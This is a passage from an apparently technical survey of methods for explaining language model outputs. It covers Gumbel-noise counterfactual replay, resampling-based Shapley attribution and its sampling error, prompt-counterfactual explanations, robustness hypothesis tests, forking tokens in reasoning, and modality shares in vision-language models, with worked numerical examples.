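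Under truncated sampling, if a changed prompt pushes even one recorded token outside the top-k or top-p set, the whole text has a probability of zero and a log-probability of minus infinity. Analysts can avoid this by scoring with the model's full distribution, but the user's answer was not sampled from that distribution.

### Keeping the noise instead of the text

An analyst can also ask what the user would have received if the prompt had been different but the randomness in sampling had been the same. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's terms, this is a *counterfactual* question about one particular answer, whereas running the model afresh on a new prompt is an *intervention*. To answer the counterfactual question, the analyst has to separate the random part of the sampling from the part that depends on the prompt.

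The *Gumbel-max trick* does this. Instead of dividing an interval into segments, the decoder adds a separate random number to each token's logit and takes the token with the highest total:

$$y_t=\arg\max_i\,(z_i+g_i),\qquad g_i=-\log(-\log u_i).$$

Each uᵢ is an independent random number between 0 and 1, which the formula turns into *Gumbel noise*. With this noise, a token's chance of having the highest total is exactly its softmax probability. This is because the highest total among the other tokens also follows a Gumbel distribution, shifted by L, the logarithm of the sum of their exponentiated logits. The probability that one shifted Gumbel variable exceeds another depends only on the difference between their shifts. Token i therefore has the highest total with probability 1/(1 + e^(L − zᵢ)), which is the softmax formula rearranged. If the temperature is not 1, the decoder first divides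 the logits by the temperature.

With the noise fixed, the prompt alone determines the model's output. Two groups independently applied this to language models in 2024. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) saves the state of the random number generator at every step to reproduce the original noise. Reusing the initial seed isn't enough when the changed text has a different number of tokens, because the noise would then fall on the wrong steps.

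Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, infer noise that could have produced a saved answer when the original noise was not recorded. At each step, they draw the observed token's total (its logit plus noise) from the distribution of the maximum over all tokens. They then draw a total for every other token, conditioned on being lower than the observed token's. Subtracting each token's logit from its total gives the noise.

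### A replay with three tokens

Tokens A, B and C from the previous section have logits 2, 1 and 0. If the recorded output was B, one possible draw gives totals of 2.3 for A, 2.9 for B and 0.4 for C, so B wins. The analyst keeps the noise from this draw and changes the prompt. In this example, one new prompt lowers B's logit to 0.8, another lowers it to 0.2, and neither changes the logits of A or C.

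| Token | Original logit | Recovered noise | Original total | Total with B at 0.8 | Total with B at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| B | 1 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| C | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Output | | | B | B | A |

The milder change cuts B's probability from 0.245 to 0.210, but the output is still B. The larger one cuts it to 0.127, and the output becomes A.

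Other noise could also have produced B, so a single replay is only one sample of what might have happened. Any noise that selects B with the lower logit would also have selected it with the higher one, so B is still selected after the larger change in 0.127/0.245, or 52%, of the possible cases.

For a longer answer, the analyst repeats this at each position. Once a replay picks a different token, the model computes later logits from the new text, but the noise at each position stays the same.

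### What replay has found

Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B-Instruct write a story about a Captain Lyra who searches for a golden island. They then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. With new sampling noise, the story diverged after a few words. With the original noise, it stayed the same for longer, but Maeve was reunited with a lost love, whereas Lyra had ended up alone. Only the name differed between Lyra's story and this second rerun, so under this model of sampling the name accounts for the new ending.

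Chatzi and colleagues also changed single tokens in the answers to 2,000 user prompts. Replayed continuations were closer to the originals than fresh ones for both models and across the sampling settings. In another experiment, Llama generated 114 fictional people for a census. The median income was the same for men and women, but changing one person's sex and replaying the noise revealed a difference. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose.

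Ravfogel and colleagues changed the model instead of the prompt. They used MEMIT, a method for editing single facts in a model's weights, to make GPT2-XL place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. An ideal edit would leave unrelated sentences unchanged. They replayed text that began with the opening words of random Wikipedia sentences. The median difference from the original was about 10–15% for this edit and a similar one about koalas. The other techniques they tested, which included instruction tuning, changed the text more.

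They also replayed 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris. The edited model named Rome in 54.6% of the replays and still named Paris in 45.4%. The second figure probably overstates how often the edited model would name Paris in fresh samples, because every original sentence had said Paris and the recovered noise favours the token sampled the first time. Other details changed along with the city. In one case, the museum's founder changed from "Bernard le Gendre" to "Pope Hadrian" and the date from 1308 to 1108.

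Replay can also show that a false statement changes easily when the model is modified. An original Llama 3 model wrote that Richard Joseph Grosh was born on October 28, 1935, and had been a director of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The replay with the instruction-tuned version gave his birth date as October 24 and called him a politician. Ravfogel and colleagues say he was an academic, so both careers were false.

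In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) apply replay to human-written text. They recover noise that would have led a language model to produce a student's essay, then replay it with a request for a higher or lower score on some criterion. A multiplier on the noise controls how closely the revision follows the original. On one dataset, their method beat three alternatives on both similarity to the original and agreement with the intended score. On the other, one alternative stayed closer to the original but rarely achieved the intended score. The method is useful for teaching, but the recovered noise only helps keep the texts similar, since it did not produce the student's essay.

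### The same probabilities, different counterfactuals

The main objection to replay is that Gumbel noise is only one way to sample from a distribution. Other methods give each token the same probability as Gumbel sampling does but imply different counterfactuals, so no number of ordinary samples can show which counterfactual is correct.

In the interval method from the previous section, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give A the interval from 0 to 0.665, B the interval from 0.665 to 0.910, and C the rest. A random number of 0.88 therefore gives B. Suppose a new prompt lowers A's logit to 1 and leaves the others unchanged. A's interval shrinks, B's moves to between 0.422 and 0.845, and the same 0.88 gives C. The output changes from B to C even though B's probability has risen from 0.245 to 0.422 and the ratio of B's probability to C's is unchanged. Of all the random numbers that originally gave B, 27%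 now give C. If the software had listed B first, none would, so the counterfactual depends on the arbitrary order of the vocabulary.

With Gumbel noise, B would remain the output every time, because only A's total has fallen. This is an instance of *counterfactual stability*, under which a replay may switch to another token only if the change raised that token's probability by a larger factor than the original token's. Stability is a reasonable requirement, but Gumbel noise is not the only mechanism that meets it. Chatzi and colleagues also cite work by Haugh and Singal showing that stability can allow counterfactuals it was meant to exclude, and they note that it may not hold under top-k and top-p sampling.

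Ravfogel and colleagues defend their choice with a uniqueness theorem. If a draw among three or more tokens works by adding independent noise from a single distribution to each logit and picking the token with the highest total, only Gumbel noise gives the softmax probabilities. The theorem is sound, but it applies only if the draw works that way. They justify that assumption by its long use in research on human choice, which is not evidence about how a particular decoder works. An analyst can replay the actual draw if the software's sampling method and random numbers were recorded. Otherwise, the counterfactual depends partly on a conventional assumption about how the draw was made.

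### Replaying the meaning instead of the tokens

Even with the right noise, a replay preserves tokens but not their meaning. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a text adventure. An agent meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. In the counterfactual scene, it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face the animal. Token-level replay favours "2" again, so a cautious choice becomes a reckless one. If the new scene has more options, the extra ones have no recovered noise.

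Their alternative assigns each action a category, such as cautious or bold. It then works in three steps:

1. Infer the noise that could have led to the observed category, which here is cautious.
2. Use that noise to predict the category in the new situation.
3. Choose among the model's possible actions there, giving more weight to those that fit the predicted category.

The method needs only samples from the model, so it also works when a company withholds the probabilities. However, it needs many samples, and someone has to choose the categories or have another model propose them.

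Pona and colleagues tested the method on 250 short biographies by GPT2-XL, with an intervention that shifted the model from male to female subjects. When they used profession as the category, the most likely profession changed in 4% of cases, compared with 40% for token-level replay. They also changed one token of a prompt and tracked the emotion of the continuation, and the figures for the same model were 2% and 32%. The advantage was smaller when another language model chose the categories, with figures of 27% and 54%.

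The method partly guarantees these results, because it conditions on the category whose stability it then measures. If shifting a model towards female subjects turns surgeons into nurses, the method can hide that change, whereas token-level replay can expose it. Holding the profession steady makes sense for producing the same biography with a different gender, but not for finding out what the intervention did.

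## Explaining what a model tends to produce

Sometimes the target is a property of the answer, such as whether the model gives any date for Orla Fenwick's birthday. The analyst then has to explain the rate at which outputs have that property, and can estimate it by *resampling*, which means running the model many times on the same prompt and counting. Resampling doesn't require token probabilities, as fixed-output scoring does, but the analyst needs a way to decide whether each output has the property, such as a text search, a human reader or a second model.

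The rate at which a model produces a given kind of output can be repeatable even if the exact text is not. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) distinguish *bitwise determinism*, where every run gives the same text, from *distributional reproducibility*, where only the frequencies of the outcomes stay the same. Explaining a rate requires only distributional reproducibility. The paper also argues that deterministic runs hide rare failures, which is true of a single greedy run. If 1% of outputs are dangerous, even ten sampled runs will include no dangerous output about 90% of the time. But the paper's broader case against deterministic inference goes too far, because a deterministic server can still sample at random, as SGLang's does.

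### How many runs an attribution needs

Suppose a company's filter flags some of a model's outputs, and an analyst suspects two sentences in the prompt, a and b.

| Sentences in the prompt | Probability p of a flagged output | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| a only | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| b only | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Both | 0.7 | 0.21 |

Sentence a adds 0.5 and sentence b adds 0.1, whether or not the other is present. Their Shapley values are therefore 0.5 and 0.1, which sum to the gap of 0.6.

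The analyst doesn't know these probabilities and has to estimate each one from n runs. An estimate of p from n independent runs has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. All four estimates enter the Shapley value of b with a weight of plus or minus one half, so its variance is a quarter of their combined variance:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi_b)=\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{0.09+0.24+0.16+0.21}{n}=\frac{0.175}{n}.$$

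The standard deviation is the square root of this, 0.42/√n. It is the same for a, whose value uses the same four estimates.

With 10 runs per subset, the standard deviation of each estimated effect is 0.13. The effect of a is clear, but the effect of b is smaller than the standard deviation, and its estimate is zero or negative about 29% of the time. The ranking is more reliable. The difference between the two Shapley values equals the difference between the rates with a alone and with b alone, so a ranks above b about 96% of the time.

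About 70 runs per subset reduce the standard deviation to 0.05, half the effect of b. Halving the standard deviation always takes four times as many runs. For an 80% chance of detecting b's effect with a conventional test at the 5% level, the analyst needs about 137 runs per subset.

### Shapley values that do not add up

*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines which Shapley axioms still hold when the scores are random. The most direct implementation runs the model again every time the formula calls for a subset's score. For example, it measures the rate for *a* alone twice, because that rate enters the Shapley value of *a* with a plus sign and that of *b* with a minus sign. If the filter flags six of the ten outputs in the first batch and four of the ten in the second, the two terms leave a remainder of ½(0.6 − 0.4) = 0.1 instead of cancelling. The values then no longer sum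 to the difference between the scores for the full and empty prompts, which violates the efficiency axiom.

*Caching* restores efficiency. The software stores the first score for each subset and reuses it, so the terms cancel exactly. With ten input parts, caching also reduces the number of scores needed from 10,240 to 1,024.

Naudot and colleagues conclude that averaging over more runs does not restore efficiency. This is correct for any finite number of runs, but efficiency still holds in expectation. Both batches for a subset have the same expected score, so their scores cancel on average and the expected attributions sum to the expected gap. The discrepancy shrinks as n grows.

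Caching does not make the total accurate either. In the example with two sentences, the sum of the attributions varies around 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.59/√n when the software redraws every score, and 0.55/√n when it caches them. The cached version needs only half as many runs, but at n = 10 its total still has a standard deviation of 0.17. With caching, the attributions sum exactly to a gap that may be wrong. Naudot and colleagues warn that caching can make the model seem less random to users than it is. An analyst can reduce this risk by rebuilding the cache several times and reporting how much the attributions vary.

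Their guarantees for the null-player and symmetry axioms apply only when the measured scores are exactly equal. Random outputs make exact equality rare, even for a sentence that has no effect. Two batches of ten runs with the same underlying rate of 0.6 give the same count only about 18% of the time. An irrelevant sentence will therefore usually get a small positive or negative score.

In a small accompanying experiment, Naudot and colleagues gave gpt-4.1-mini lists of symptoms from a public dataset and asked which disease the patient most likely had, at a temperature of 0.2. They treated each symptom as an input part and scored each subset by how similar its answer was to the answer for the full list. They measured similarity by comparing *embeddings*, numerical representations of the meaning of each text. The direct Shapley calculation was the standard. As the number of symptoms varied,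 the cached version matched it most consistently, and removing one symptom at a time matched it least consistently. A faster method that calculates Shapley values within a sliding window of three symptoms fell between the two.

Naudot and colleagues used one model and one dataset, did not state how many patient records they tested, and based their timings on two runs per list length. Their standard also comes from random draws, so some of each mismatch is noise in the standard. In addition, their score measures resemblance to one sampled answer. If the full list led to "influenza" in 60% of runs and "pneumonia" in 40%, the attributions would depend on which answer the model gave first.

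### Where the noise comes from

When a model grades the outputs, its grades also add noise. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, measured this noise in a system that divides credit for a summary among the Amazon reviews it draws on. GPT-4o writes a summary from each subset of the reviews, then grades each summary from 0 to 10.

To isolate the variation caused by grading, they kept the summaries fixed and repeated the grading ten times at each of four temperatures. The variance of the Shapley values was lowest but still noticeable at temperature zero, slightly higher at 0.1, and much larger at 0.5 and 1.0. Summaries of the same reviews also became less consistent as the temperature rose. Their average similarity fell from 0.98 at temperature zero to 0.73 at temperature 1, on a scale where 1 means identical embeddings.

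In a separate experiment that repeated both steps, 53% of the variance in the scores came from the summaries and 47% from the grading. Ye and Yoganarasimhan therefore average four grades per summary. With the summaries fixed, this reduced the variance of the Shapley values from about 0.25 to 0.05. But averaging grades can't remove the variation between summaries, and their main experiment uses only one summary per subset. About 65% of the variance in the scores therefore remains (53% plus a quarter of 47%). They call their Shapley values exact, but this is true only for the one set of summaries they used.

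Estimating the variance also takes many runs. In a test with one query and four reviews, Ye and Yoganarasimhan graded each summary twice and increased the number of summaries per subset from one to two. The measured variance fell from 0.151 to 0.032. Averaging two independent summaries should only halve the variance, so the nearly fivefold drop suggests that six repetitions per figure were too few to estimate it reliably.

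### Prompt changes that lower a rate

Some users would rather know which words to change than how much each word contributed. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, adapt counterfactual explanations to generators. They identify four challenges and propose a solution to each:

- **The output is a whole text, not a decision.** They pass it to a classifier that scores one characteristic, such as toxicity, and treat the generator and the classifier as a single system.
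- **Most older methods ignore the order of the input.** They divide the prompt into words, sentences or larger units and leave the rest of the text in place.
- **A removed piece needs some replacement.** They mostly use underscores, which indicate to the model that something is hidden.
- **The same prompt gives different outputs.** They run each prompt many times and combine the classifier's scores, for instance into an average or a rate.

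A *prompt-counterfactual explanation* is a set of prompt pieces that, when masked together, move the combined score across a chosen threshold. Masking only some of them must not be enough to do this.

Goethals and colleagues had GPT-2, a 2019 model, respond 100 times to "Create a horrible short story about a dog". The average sentiment was negative, although some stories were positive. When they removed the word "horrible", the average rose above zero, so that word explains the negative average. Many of the new stories were still negative. If the user had required very negative stories to be rare, the explanation would have been different, or there might have been none.

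The search algorithm has five steps:

1. Run the original prompt several times, and continue only if its score is above the threshold.
2. Mask each piece in turn and run each changed prompt the same number of times.
3. Return every piece that brings the score below the threshold on its own.
4. Combine the remaining pieces into sets and test the smallest sets first, skipping any set that contains an explanation already found.
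5. Stop after a fixed number of explanations or when time runs out. The case studies used limits of five explanations and 60 seconds.

Goethals and colleagues applied this to two fairly small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B. The first case study used news headlines as prompts, and a classifier judged whether the resulting articles leaned right. The headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation" produced right-leaning articles in 8 of 10 runs with each model. Masking "RFK" reduced this to 3 for Llama, and masking either "Trump" or "accusation" reduced it to 0 for OLMo.

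Masking the word "to" also reduced OLMo's count from 8 to 1. That drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but "to" has no political content. A row of underscores in the middle of a headline may change the kind of text the model writes, whichever word it hides. Goethals and colleagues got comparable results with explicit mask tokens, but those also leave a visible gap. Replacing words with neutral alternatives would be a better check.

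### Whether ten runs are enough

In the political case study, a masked word counts as an explanation if fewer than 5 of 10 runs lean right. The table shows how often a word with no effect would pass this test, and how often at least one of the headline's ten words would pass if none had any effect.

| True rate of right-leaning output | One given word passes | At least one of ten passes |
|---|---|---|
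| 0.6 | 17% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 5% | 38% |
| 0.8 | 0.6% | 6% |

An observed count of 8 in 10 doesn't show which row applies, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.44 to 0.97. The algorithm then tests pairs and larger sets, which further increases the probability that it produces an explanation by chance.

Ten runs can still reveal a very large effect. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two small counts, gives the probability of a difference at least this large if masking had no effect. For OLMo's fall from 8 to 0, that probability is 0.0007, which is convincing even after correcting for testing ten words. For Llama's fall from 8 to 3, it is 0.07 before that correction. The explanations "Trump" and "accusation" for OLMo are therefore well supported. "RFK" for Llama needs more runs, and these should be new because the original runs helped select the word.

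The evidence is stronger when Goethals and colleagues combine explanations from many headlines. They identified the 20 words that appeared most often in explanations relative to their frequency in the prompts, then selected 100 new headlines that contained many of these words. OLMo's articles leaned right 49.8% of the time for these headlines and 38.3% for 100 random ones. The two groups probably differ in topic as well, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the words. The researchers came closer by replacing the same words with synonyms, such as "Israeli prime minister" for "Netanyahu", which lowered the rate from 49.8% to 31.4%.

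Toxic output is rarer, so the second case study used 100 runs per prompt and a threshold of 5 in 100. One prompt about a Breitbart article produced toxic text from OLMo in 6 of 100 runs. If that is the true rate, a mask with no effect would pass the threshold 28% of the time. The masks the algorithm returned reduced the count to 0 or 1, which is stronger evidence that they had an effect. But a count of 0 in 100 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

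Goethals and colleagues also suggest using explanations for *red-teaming*, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. Prompts built from words in the explanations produced toxic text 3.0% of the time, compared with 2.3% for prompts built from words in the most toxic prompts. If the 100 samples in each group were independent, the standard error of this 0.7-point difference is about 2 points, so the difference is not evidence that the explanations helped.

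The third case study masked whole sentences in long story prompts and averaged the sentiment of ten outputs. The explanations contained about two sentences on average. In an argument comparing human rights with dog ownership, masking two sentences about the immorality of interfering with someone's dog lowered Llama's negative-sentiment score from 0.96 to zero.

### Testing whether a change had any effect

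Sometimes an analyst changes a prompt without knowing which property of the output might change. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, offer a test for this situation. It works as follows:

1. Draw k outputs from the original prompt and k from the changed prompt.
2. Measure the similarity of every pair of original outputs, and of every pair with one output from each prompt. The paper uses embeddings for this.
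3. Calculate a number T for how much these two sets of similarities differ.
4. Shuffle all 2k outputs into two random groups and calculate T again. Repeat this B times.

The p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{shuffles with } T \text{ at least as large as the original}\}}{1+B}.$$

If the change had no effect, it doesn't matter which prompt an output came from, so the original value of T should look like the values from shuffled outputs. The test shuffles the outputs rather than the similarities because the 45 pairwise similarities among ten outputs are not independent. Shuffling requires no further runs of the model.

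Rauba and colleagues tried this by putting instructions such as "Act as a doctor" before a healthcare question. They expected roles such as comedian or child to change the answers, but not medical roles. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, none of the eight tests with medical roles was significant at the 5% level, while five of the eight with other roles were. For seven smaller models, 7 of 28 tests with medical roles were significant, as were 6 of 28 with other roles.

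Rauba and colleagues conclude that the smaller models are less robust. Their results show that these models did not respond to the roles as expected. But with 72 tests at the 5% level, we would expect between three and four significant results by chance even if no role had any effect. The paper recommends dividing the significance level by the number of tests, a *Bonferroni correction*, and drawing more outputs to make up for the stricter standard, but the stars in its results correspond to the ordinary levels for single tests.

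The test can only detect differences that affect the similarity scores. An embedding model might give "March 12" and "June 3" nearly the same embedding because both are dates, so the test could miss a prompt change that replaced one with the other. Rauba and colleagues also found effects harder to detect in longer prompts. A significant result shows that the distribution changed but not how, so an analyst who cares about a particular property will usually learn more by comparing its rate under the two prompts.

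### Which step of the reasoning decided the answer

Fixed-output scoring works poorly when a model reasons at length, because the recorded reasoning can reveal the answer. Resampling avoids this problem if the analyst keeps the text only up to a chosen point and has the model generate the rest repeatedly. The distribution of final answers then shows how far the answer was already determined at that point.

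Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, did this at the level of single tokens. They generated one answer, the *base path*, and recorded the likely alternatives at each position. For each position and each likely token, they put that token after the preceding text and sampled a batch of continuations. A language model then extracted the final answer from each one. If oₜ,w is the distribution of final answers after token w at position t, the distribution at that position is

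$$o_t=\sum_w p(w\mid x,\,y_{<t})\;o_{t,w}.$$

Suppose the next token in an answer about Orla Fenwick is either "The", with probability 0.7, or "I", with probability 0.3. The answer goes on to give a date 80% of the time after "The" and 10% of the time after "I". Before the model picks a token, the chance of a date is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59. If it picks "The", the chance rises to 0.8. Bigelow and colleagues call a token a *forking token* if replacing it with a likely alternative leads to a very different outcome.

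They also weighted each continuation by its own probability. Likely continuations already appear more often in a random sample, so this extra weight probably exaggerates their share.

To find forking tokens automatically, they tracked how far oₜ had moved from its starting point and fitted a statistical model to detect abrupt changes. They accepted a change when, under the fitted model, at least one change was more than nine times as probable as none. In a second analysis, they looked for alternatives to the base path's tokens that would have led to a different outcome.

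Bigelow and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on seven tasks and found abrupt changes in many answers. In one question from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts, the most common final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until token 34. At that token, the distribution abruptly concentrated on a wrong answer, Mia Sara. The original response was generated by greedy decoding, so a user who relied on that method would have received the wrong answer. The probabilities of the last few tokens would not have revealed the change, because those tokens were nearly certain given the earlier text.

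Some forking tokens were content words, such as the year in a question about the British head of state, while others were punctuation marks or spaces. A punctuation mark or space of this kind is a cause in that changing it changes the outcome, but it explains little about why the model gives one answer rather than the other. GPT-3.5 is an old model that did not reason at the length of current ones, so forking tokens may be more or less common today.

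Sentences are a more natural unit for long reasoning. Naudot and colleagues suggest treating reasoning steps as input parts and cite *Thought Anchors* (2025), by Bogdan, Macar and colleagues. That study measures a sentence's influence by comparing the final answers in 100 continuations that follow it with those that follow a replacement with a different meaning. The most influential sentences were typically ones in which the model made a plan or went back on an earlier step.

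The replacement sentence must have a different meaning because a model often writes the same thing again. Suppose the reasoning contains "The newsletter gives March 12", and the final answer is "March 12" in 95% of continuations. When the analyst deletes the sentence and resamples, 90% of the replacements restate the date and still lead to "March 12" 95% of the time. The other 10% have a different meaning and lead to "March 12" only 20% of the time. The average after deletion is 87.5%, a drop of only 7.5 percentage points, so the sentence seems to matter very little. If the analyst counts only the replacements with a different meaning, the drop is 75 points.

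Both figures are correct, but the first describes the loss of one sentence and the second describes the loss of the information in it. The second is harder to estimate because only about 10 of 100 replacements are usable. The model may also restate the date later, which would hide the effect again. *Thought Branches* (2025) addresses this with a method by Senthooran Rajamanoharan that resamples repeatedly to measure a sentence's *resilience*, or how persistently its content returns after removal.

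### What resampling costs

The number of tokens a model has to generate is roughly the number of subsets, times the number of runs per subset, times the number of tokens per output. For the flagged sentences a and b, 4 subsets with 70 runs each and 500 tokens per output come to 140,000 tokens.

The total number of runs grows with the number of input parts, but more slowly than the number of subsets. Eight parts have 256 subsets, but each Shapley value averages over many more differences than with two parts, so some of the noise cancels. If the variances are similar to those in the two-sentence example, five or six runs per subset are enough for the same standard deviation of 0.05, and the total rises from 280 runs to about 1,400.

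A calculation of this size cost Ye and Yoganarasimhan about $1.30 per query with GPT-4o. For eight reviews, they generated one summary for each of the 255 non-empty subsets and graded each summary four times. At the 400 million monthly queries they cite for the search company Perplexity, this would cost more than $520 million a month. To save money, they group similar reviews and treat each group as one part. In one example, eight reviews formed six groups, which reduced the number of subsets from 255 to 63.

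How much computation grouping saves depends on how much error is acceptable. Across 48 queries, fine groups needed 60% of the computation of the full calculation, with an average error of 12%. Very coarse groups needed 2%, with an error of 26%. That is only modestly more accurate than dividing the credit according to each review's relevance to the query, which had an error of 32% and needs no extra runs of the model.

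Resampling long reasoning takes far more computation. If an analyst resamples 100 times at each of 200 sentences, and the remaining text averages 5,000 tokens, the model must generate 100 million tokens to explain one answer. Fixed-output scoring needs only one pass through the model for each changed prompt. An analyst with access to probabilities can therefore use it to choose a few candidate sentences, then resample only at those.

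## Inputs and outputs that mix text and images

When a user photographs a banana and asks a model what colour it is, the answer "yellow" can come from the photograph or from the many mentions of yellow bananas in the training text. An explanation has to show how much the image and the question each contributed to the answer. For text-to-image models, it has to show which words of the prompt, if any, account for a given part of the picture.

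### From pixels to tokens

*Vision-language models* that write text share a basic structure, which Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, describe. In a typical model, an image and a question go through five steps:

1. Software cuts the image into square *patches*. An image of 336 by 336 pixels, cut into squares of 14 pixels, has 576 of them.
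2. An image encoder, which is itself a neural network, turns each patch into a vector.
3. A *projection*, often a small trained network, converts these vectors into the form in which the language model represents words.
4. The language model receives the converted patches and the words as one sequence, and its attention mechanism mixes information within and between them.
5. The model generates the answer token by token.

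Attribution is difficult at almost every step. Cutting an image into patches produces hundreds of them, compared with perhaps a dozen words in the text. Twelve words have 4,096 subsets, while 576 patches have about 10¹⁷³, so an analyst has to merge patches or test a tiny sample of the subsets.

Removing a patch from an image is also harder than removing a word from a sentence, because something has to fill the space it leaves. Analysts often paint the patch black. But if the question is about colour, a black square is evidence for the answer "black", and a blurred patch still shows roughly what colour it was.

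The encoder mixes information between patches, so the vector for a corner of the table may carry information about the banana in the middle. Painting over the banana before the encoder runs removes that information everywhere, whereas deleting the banana's own vectors afterwards may leave some of it in the corner's vector. A heat map of these vectors shows where the model holds information, which may differ from where that information appeared in the photograph. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) find in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* that such maps are full of stray bright spots. They cite several explanations, including *attention sinks*, which are tokens that collect attention whatever they contain.

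Attention weights alone do not explain a model's output, because a weight determines only how much of a vector the model mixes in. A weight of 0.6 on a vector whose relevant component is 0.1 adds 0.06, while a weight of 0.2 on a component of 1 adds 0.2. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) point out in *MM-SHAP* that because weights are never negative, they also cannot show when a word counts against a result, as the wrong word in a caption should.

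Each generated token can have a different explanation. In "The banana is green", "green" may depend on the photograph, while "is" may depend almost entirely on grammar.

### A yellow banana and a green one

Suppose a model gives the following probabilities to the correct colour in two photographs. "Question alone" means the picture is blank, and "image alone" means the question is missing. With neither the question nor the picture, the probability is zero.

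| | "Yellow" for a yellow banana | "Green" for a green banana |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Image alone | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Shapley value of the question | 0.825 | 0.425 |
| Shapley value of the image | 0.125 | 0.475 |
| Interaction | 0.05 | 0.75 |

For the green banana, the question adds 0.05 if it comes first and 0.80 if it comes after the image, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.425. The *interaction* is the joint effect of the question and image minus the sum of their separate effects, which is 0.90 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.75.

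In the green banana example, neither the question nor the image does much without the other. The question tells the model to name the banana's colour, and the image supplies the colour. Their Shapley values nevertheless look like separate contributions of similar size, and the question gets almost half of the credit although it contains no hint that this banana is green.

For the yellow banana, the question gets 87% of the credit for the model's answer. The model can still use the image, since it answers "green" when the banana is green. The photograph of the yellow banana adds little because "yellow" is already the likely answer from the question alone.

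Interactions can also be negative, which is a sign of redundancy. In the earlier example of two documents that give Orla Fenwick's birthday, each document's Shapley value was 0.31 whether either was enough or both were necessary. But the interaction is 0.64 − 0.64 − 0.64 + 0.02 = −0.62 if either document is enough, and 0.64 − 0.02 − 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.62 if both are necessary. The calculation would be the same if one source were a newsletter and the other a photograph of her gravestone.

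### Measuring each modality's share

Researchers used to measure a model's reliance on images by deleting the images and measuring the drop in accuracy. LXMERT, an early vision-language model, correctly answers 72.5% of the questions in VQA, a standard dataset of questions about photographs, compared with 31% without the image and 8% without the question. As Parcalabescu and Frank argue, this comparison tells us more about the task than about the model, since the words "How many" already show that the answer is a number. The method also fails for wrong answers. If a model misreads a photograph, its answer may be wrong with or without the photograph, so the photograph's measured contribution is zero even though it caused the mistake.

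MM-SHAP uses the model's output score instead of its accuracy. It calculates a Shapley value φ for every word and patch, then adds up the absolute values within each modality:

$$\Phi_T=\sum_{j\in\text{text}}|\phi_j|,\qquad \Phi_I=\sum_{j\in\text{image}}|\phi_j|,\qquad \text{text share}=\frac{\Phi_T}{\Phi_T+\Phi_I}.$$

If the question and the image each count as one part, the text share is 87% and the image share is 13% for the yellow banana. For the green banana, the text share is 47% and the image share is 53%.

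Parcalabescu and Frank applied this to models that score how well a caption matches a photograph. They replaced missing words with a mask token and set missing patches to black. The table shows the average text share for photographs from MSCOCO, a large collection of captioned images.

| Model | Matching caption | Random caption |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.3% | 52.9% |
| LXMERT | 35.5% | 62.8% |
| ALBEF, tuned to retrieve MSCOCO images | 63.4% | 54.3% |

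Earlier studies disagreed about whether such models rely mainly on text or on images, and these figures suggest that there is no general answer. When given a wrong caption, LXMERT switched from relying mostly on the image to relying mostly on the text. The balance also depends on further training. On VALSE, a benchmark of subtly altered captions, ALBEF's text share averaged 56.0% after training to locate objects and 62.4% after training to answer questions.

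The text share does not track the model's accuracy. When the VALSE counting test changed so that a preference for small numbers no longer helped, LXMERT's accuracy fell from 69.2% to 42.6%, but its text share hardly moved, from 47.3% to 46.4%. Parcalabescu and Frank present this stability as a strength, because they want a measure that is independent of accuracy. But a developer who watched only the text share would have missed the drop in accuracy.

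Summing absolute values also makes the image total depend on how finely the analyst divides the image. Two neighbouring patches with Shapley values of 0.3 and −0.3 together add 0.6 to the total, but a coarser division might have merged them into a single patch with a value near zero. Sampling errors add up in the same way. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore match the number of patches to the length of the text, which gives 16 patches for most of their samples.

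### Text shares in models that write

The models in that study choose or score an answer. In the later study, Parcalabescu and Frank extended MM-SHAP to four models that generate text, each with 7 billion parameters. They calculated a Shapley value for each input part's effect on each output token. For each output token, they divided these values by the sum of their absolute values, so that tokens with a high probability would not dominate. They then averaged the ratios over the answer and computed the shares as before.

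On 100 questions from VQA, the text share was 87% for BakLLaVA, 97% for LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral, 89% for LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna and 85% for mPLUG-Owl3. It was 1 to 30 percentage points lower when the models explained their answers. Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that the models depend heavily on text.

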